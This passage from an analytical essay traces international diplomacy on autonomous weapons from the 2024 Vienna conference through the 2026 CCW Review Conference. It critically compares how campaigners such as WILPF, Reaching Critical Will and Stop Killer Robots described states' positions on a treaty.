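Reaching Critical Will's practical information was less dependable. Before the conference, its *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* gave 27 April as the date of the campaigners' forum, but Article 36 and the ministry's announcement both give 28 April.

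### What WILPF told the conference

In its own brief statement, WILPF argued that autonomous weapons are more than pieces of technology. A system that selects people as targets has to sort them into categories, and WILPF expects the sorting to follow existing inequalities of race, class, gender and sexual orientation, so that people will be harmed because of who they are and where they live. WILPF connected this to "full spectrum dominance", the idea that a state can watch and control individuals anywhere at any time. It added that in a patriarchal world the weapons will reinforce discriminatory gender norms and be used for gender-based violence.

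In the published text, WILPF urged its listeners to "look beyond the 'killer robot' itself", oppose the systems of domination behind it, and move money from war to peace, but it did not ask for a treaty.

Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 spoke in the same session and made the more usual argument that a treaty was urgent and willing states should start negotiations. Article 36 published her speech as *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation* (Minor, 2024). WILPF may have felt free to discuss something else because its coalition, Stop Killer Robots, had already spoken near the start.

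WILPF's analysis is strongest on weapons that target people. A system that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't sort anyone by race or gender, so the claim that autonomous weapons will "inevitably" harm people on the basis of identity is too broad. The statement explains why a treaty alone would not satisfy WILPF, since governments could give up one kind of weapon and stay just as militarised, but it gave the diplomats little they could put into a legal text.

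On 7 May Reaching Critical Will published the first *AWS Diplomacy Report*, with an editorial titled "Building Momentum to Ban AWS". WILPF also sent the Secretary-General a written submission under resolution 78/241, drawing on RCW's longer papers. Reaching Critical Will (2024) announced the submission in the June newsletter. RCW had already resumed its coverage of Geneva, and the newsletter also linked to its new report on a GGE consultation of 6 June.

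### A way out of Geneva, or pressure on it

Stop Killer Robots, which had 60 campaigners in Vienna, wrote that the wide attendance "clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" for binding rules. But attendance shows only interest, and opponents of a treaty also attended. Klare was more careful, reporting strong support for regulating the weapons but no conclusion on how to do it, and he named governments on both sides.

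Klare also thought that most participants favoured "abandoning the CCW". Aguirre did, calling the CCW process "a dead end" and asking for negotiations in the General Assembly. But the states Klare listed had supported negotiating a treaty, not necessarily abandoning the CCW, and many governments still wanted to negotiate in the CCW two years later. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 of the 76 states that backed moving to negotiations were parties to the CCW.

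Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the Vienna Center, argued that Austria had organised the conference to push states to break with the existing discussions. The argument appeared in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) outlines it.

A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Kmentt had already helped take one issue out of a deadlocked forum, and a biographical note in Kmentt's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026) describes the ambassador as an architect of the nuclear ban treaty. Bilgeri wrote that "the hesitancy of a few States should not stop the rest of us". Schallenberg hoped for a "spirit of Vienna" that would start a process.

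However, Austria was careful not to present it that way. In its submission, it praised the GGE's work and called the American and Dutch initiatives on military AI "complementary and valuable". It also gave the floor to the GGE's chair, In den Bosch, who hoped in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference* that the exchanges in Vienna would "energize our discussion" in Geneva, and reminded the audience that the important actors were already taking part there.

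Austria also did not invite governments back to sign a treaty, although Canada had done so with landmines. It took the Vienna summary to the General Assembly, where Russia had no veto. Hoppenbrouwers was probably right that Austria wanted states to stop depending on the CCW. But Austria built up a second forum while the CCW was still meeting, so governments that wanted a treaty did not have to choose between them.

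## The 2025 New York consultations and the meetings since

The second forum opened in New York a year after the Vienna conference. On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, open to governments and non-governmental organisations. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, had approved the text a month earlier by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

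Delegates met at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. They heard expert panels and discussed humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions, but had no treaty text to negotiate.

Officials from 96 countries attended the 2025 New York consultations, fewer than the 144 states that had sent delegates to Vienna, though Human Rights Watch's *Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) treats the turnout as a sign of growing momentum. At least two dozen of the 96 had not joined the CCW, which is a better argument for New York. But they were only about a third of the UN members outside the convention, so most of the governments that a wider forum was meant to bring in seem to have stayed away. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* describes the New York meeting as the first at which all states had "a seat at the table",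 which is true only of UN meetings, because the Vienna conference had been open to all.

Reaching Critical Will published two issues of its *AWS Diplomacy Report* on the consultations, one before and one after, eight days apart. It lists no other issues in that volume. It also set up an archive page, *2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, with documents, statements and advice for civil society groups on taking part.

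### The charges against six governments

Varella wrote the editorial for the first issue, *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She blamed "a handful of heavily militarised states" for blocking negotiations in Geneva, and named Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States.

According to Varella, some of these governments had used procedural arguments to stall or prevent discussion. They had objected to observers taking part and threatened to block reports unless other delegations met their conditions. They had also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" and tried to confine the talks to international humanitarian law, which would exclude human rights law, international criminal law and ethics.

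Varella didn't say what each government had done, so a reader can't tell whether Australia behaved like Russia. Her links lead to back issues of RCW's own *CCW Report*. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch also accused a few military powers of exploiting the consensus rule, "most notably" India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The two organisations therefore agree on four of the six governments, but the case against Australia and South Korea depends more on RCW.

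### Police, borders and biased data

Acheson's (2025) editorial, *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, appeared on 15 May, two days after the meeting. Acheson thought the emphasis on human rights was an important addition to the Geneva talks. A treaty based on humanitarian law alone might let police and border guards use weapons that it denied to soldiers.

Malawi warned that algorithms in autonomous weapons could be a "catalyst of wanton killing" driven by hatred over skin colour, gender or race. Privacy International said militaries and police were getting people's data without consent and could use it to target them. Several states and civil society groups suggested a treaty should also impose positive duties, such as helping victims, repairing environmental damage and preventing algorithmic bias.

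Human Rights Watch gave a similar account. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life. Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among the states worried that nobody could be held legally responsible for a machine's unlawful attack. But campaigners had helped create this emphasis. Human Rights Watch handed out a new report on human rights at the meeting, and Stop Killer Robots held a side event on it.

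According to Stop Killer Robots, many states, particularly in the Global South, stressed that the weapons could spread quickly, including to armed groups outside government control. Acheson's editorial did not mention this concern, which Caribbean governments had already raised in Port of Spain.

Acheson also criticised the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Its representative had suggested that developers could reduce algorithmic bias by training systems on larger, more "inclusive" datasets, or that AI companies could correct their algorithms. Acheson replied that larger datasets would give militaries and police even more data about people who had not agreed to it.

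This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that UNIDIR was wrong about bias. More representative data could make a system misidentify fewer people from a minority group and still invade their privacy. Better data also wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a machine should never select a person as a target, however accurately. Acheson's summary is brief and hostile, so it is weak evidence of how far UNIDIR thought better data would solve the problem.

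### WILPF asks for a treaty

In New York, WILPF (2025) called for an "immediate, legally binding international treaty" against developing and using autonomous weapons, which it had not done in its Vienna statement. It also wanted a moratorium on development until the treaty was ready, and it urged governments not to invest in technology companies that design or build the weapons.

WILPF repeated much of its analysis from Vienna, arguing that the weapons would reinforce existing biases and predicting that states would test them on countries in the Global South and on marginalised people elsewhere. This time it also made specific requests of diplomats.

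It also gave the example of the AI systems "Lavender" and "Where's Daddy", which Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza. WILPF cited reporting that the people confirming the targets spent only a few seconds on each one and checked only whether the name was male, a practice it called gender-based violence.

The example supports WILPF's concern about human control better than its case for banning autonomous weapons. Because a person approves each target, these systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so a ban might not affect them. A rule requiring meaningful human control over all uses of force could affect them, if its drafters made clear that checking a target for a few seconds isn't enough.

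### What "a ban" means

Acheson concludes in the editorial that "it is clear that most states want a ban on autonomous weapons." Whether this is true depends on which weapons the ban would cover.

A government can support a legally binding instrument without supporting any ban, because a treaty could consist entirely of limits on how armed forces use the weapons. It can instead support the prohibit-and-regulate approach, which would ban some systems and set rules for the rest, or a full ban on everything that meets the definition of an AWS. A full ban would outlaw a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, but under the prohibit-and-regulate approach a navy could probably keep the gun if the crew could supervise it and restrict when and where it fires.

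Acheson reports that most of the states and civil society groups strongly supported a binding instrument. Only "several" supported an outright ban on systems that can target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, which are the weapons campaigners want to prohibit under the prohibit-and-regulate approach. A few paragraphs later, Acheson writes that "most participants" wanted to ban all systems that can target humans. By the end, Acheson writes without qualification that "most states" want to ban autonomous weapons. Acheson doesn't give a count or any new evidence of states' positions that would explain the change.

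The other accounts suggest that states wanted something narrower. Stop Killer Robots, whose members include WILPF, wrote that many states had argued for the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch reported that most of the states calling for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, which is different from prohibiting systems that target people. Varella's editorial also casts some doubt on Acheson's claim about "most" states. It named only the Holy See and Mexico as having repeated their call for an explicit ban on anti-personnel systems at the GGE's previous meeting, though others may well have agreed with them.

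Acheson adds that the world also wants a ban, citing a Stop Killer Robots summary of 29 submissions to the UN Secretary-General. The submissions came from international and regional organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, so they are not evidence of what governments want. According to the campaign's summary, they favour a treaty that "prohibits and regulates".

Acheson's conclusion can be read more generously, because WILPF's New York statement describes autonomous weapons as weapons that "operate without meaningful human control". A ban based on that definition would not affect systems under proper control, and Acheson's conclusion would be close to what many states support. But Acheson also wrote of outlawing autonomous weapons, "particularly those that can target human beings", which implies a wider category. Diplomats, who make up many of RCW's readers, also use the wider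 definition.

According to Human Rights Watch, more than 120 countries, or over 60 per cent of the UN's members, back negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate the weapons. Acheson could therefore have written that most states want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

### The objection to a "parallel" track

Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected in New York to any "parallel" work on autonomous weapons. Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that a process outside the GGE would "take us backwards rather than forwards". Acheson attributed the doubts to "a few delegations", but the 21 were more than a fifth of the 96 states attending. At least 15 of them were not on Varella's list of six blockers. Acheson did not name them or give their reasons.

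The objectors had a reasonable case. Small foreign ministries can't easily staff two sets of talks, and two forums may produce conflicting definitions. Major military powers already took part in the CCW, and in May 2025 the GGE was still working on a draft that many treaty supporters liked. Russia's concern for the GGE is harder to take at face value, because Russia had held up the group's work in 2022 by refusing to adopt its agenda. Russia had also voted against holding the New York talks, joined only by Belarus and North Korea, while the other named objectors had not voted against them.

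According to Acheson, most participants replied that the consultations complemented the GGE. Brazil complained that some states treated consensus as a veto, even over agendas. Egypt argued that technology had moved much faster than diplomacy and asked whether delegates were chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate. In Acheson's account, Egypt described that mandate as almost a decade old. The GGE itself was that old, but its current mandate dated only from 2023.

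SIPRI's September 2025 study, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, helps readers understand governments that fit neither camp. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from all the UN's regional groups in confidence. Governments rarely voice some of their considerations in public, including how soon to act, whether to change the rules all at once or in stages, which states would join, and what is possible at home.

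Because the interviews were confidential, outsiders can't check which governments hold which views. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the study, and a Dutch ambassador chaired the GGE. The study recommended that states build on the GGE's draft, whatever forum or legal status they preferred. This suited the chair, but many treaty supporters wanted this too.

Turkey later took a position of the kind the study describes. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that the GGE's references to human control created no new legal standards. It wanted to keep discussing the subject in the CCW by consensus, but did not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding instrument. Turkey should therefore be counted as a participant in the discussions but not as a supporter of a treaty.

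### The General Assembly steps back

The objectors largely got what they wanted in the autumn of 2025. On 6 November the First Committee adopted its third annual resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Austria introduced the resolution with 30 co-sponsors.

The resolution did not provide for another round of consultations. States encouraged one another to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or in what form, and asked the CCW's parties to work towards finishing the GGE's draft "with a view to future negotiation". After the New York meeting, Stop Killer Robots had asked for a second meeting and for a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. It got neither, and in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) it called the omission of treaty negotiations "extremely disappointing".

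The figure of 156 is therefore a poor measure of how many states want a treaty, since a government could vote for this text while insisting that all the work stay in Geneva. The same caution applies to the 163 votes in favour of the 2026 resolution, reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

In June 2026 governments also held an exchange in Geneva on military AI, which is a wider subject than autonomous weapons and includes software that recommends targets for people to approve. SIPRI had suggested that states were missing a chance to connect the two discussions.

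### Back to the CCW

For most of 2026, the governments that wanted a treaty concentrated on the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready in a joint statement. The New York consultations had not visibly delayed support in Geneva, despite the fears of Australia's group.

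On 5 September the GGE agreed its text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold called the text "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia.

Later that month, supporters held another meeting outside the CCW, a forum in New York co-sponsored by six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and the Future of Life Institute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November. The speakers did not try to start a separate process.

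Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then submitted a detailed proposal to the CCW. They wanted a group open to all states to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The GGE had ten days of formal meetings in 2026. The seven states left the prohibitions to the negotiators. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, linked to the copy of the proposal in RCW's archive, so RCW was still collecting documents in October.

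RCW had reported on the GGE's online January consultation in Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), and on its March session in an article by Varella that WILPF republished. On its page *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, RCW also announced plans to cover the GGE's final session, the preparatory committee and the Review Conference. It is unclear whether RCW published reports on those meetings or on the June exchange. By then it had a smaller budget and probably only two staff.

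### After the Review Conference

Russia blocked the agenda when the Review Conference opened on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported such an instrument. Like the majority that Acheson reported in New York, this count shows support for binding rules but does not settle how much those rules should ban.

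Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that by Friday evening negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The parties settled for two more years of talks, again by consensus. Løvold then concluded that states wanting protection from these weapons would have to seek it elsewhere, but did not say where. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere."

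The most obvious place to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW is the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But in 2025 its members did not even arrange a second round of informal talks, so treaty supporters would have to persuade many of them to go much further. Willing states could also negotiate one on their own, as Norway and others did on cluster munitions.

A third possibility is for a majority of the CCW's parties, which means 65 of them, to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. By August, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate. But they said so while the GGE was still working by consensus, and some might not want to call a conference over Russian and American objections.

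Australia's group had wanted to keep the work in the GGE. For the next 18 months governments mostly kept it there, but Russia and the United States still prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States that opposed a second forum in 2025 because it might disrupt progress in Geneva now have a weaker reason to oppose one.
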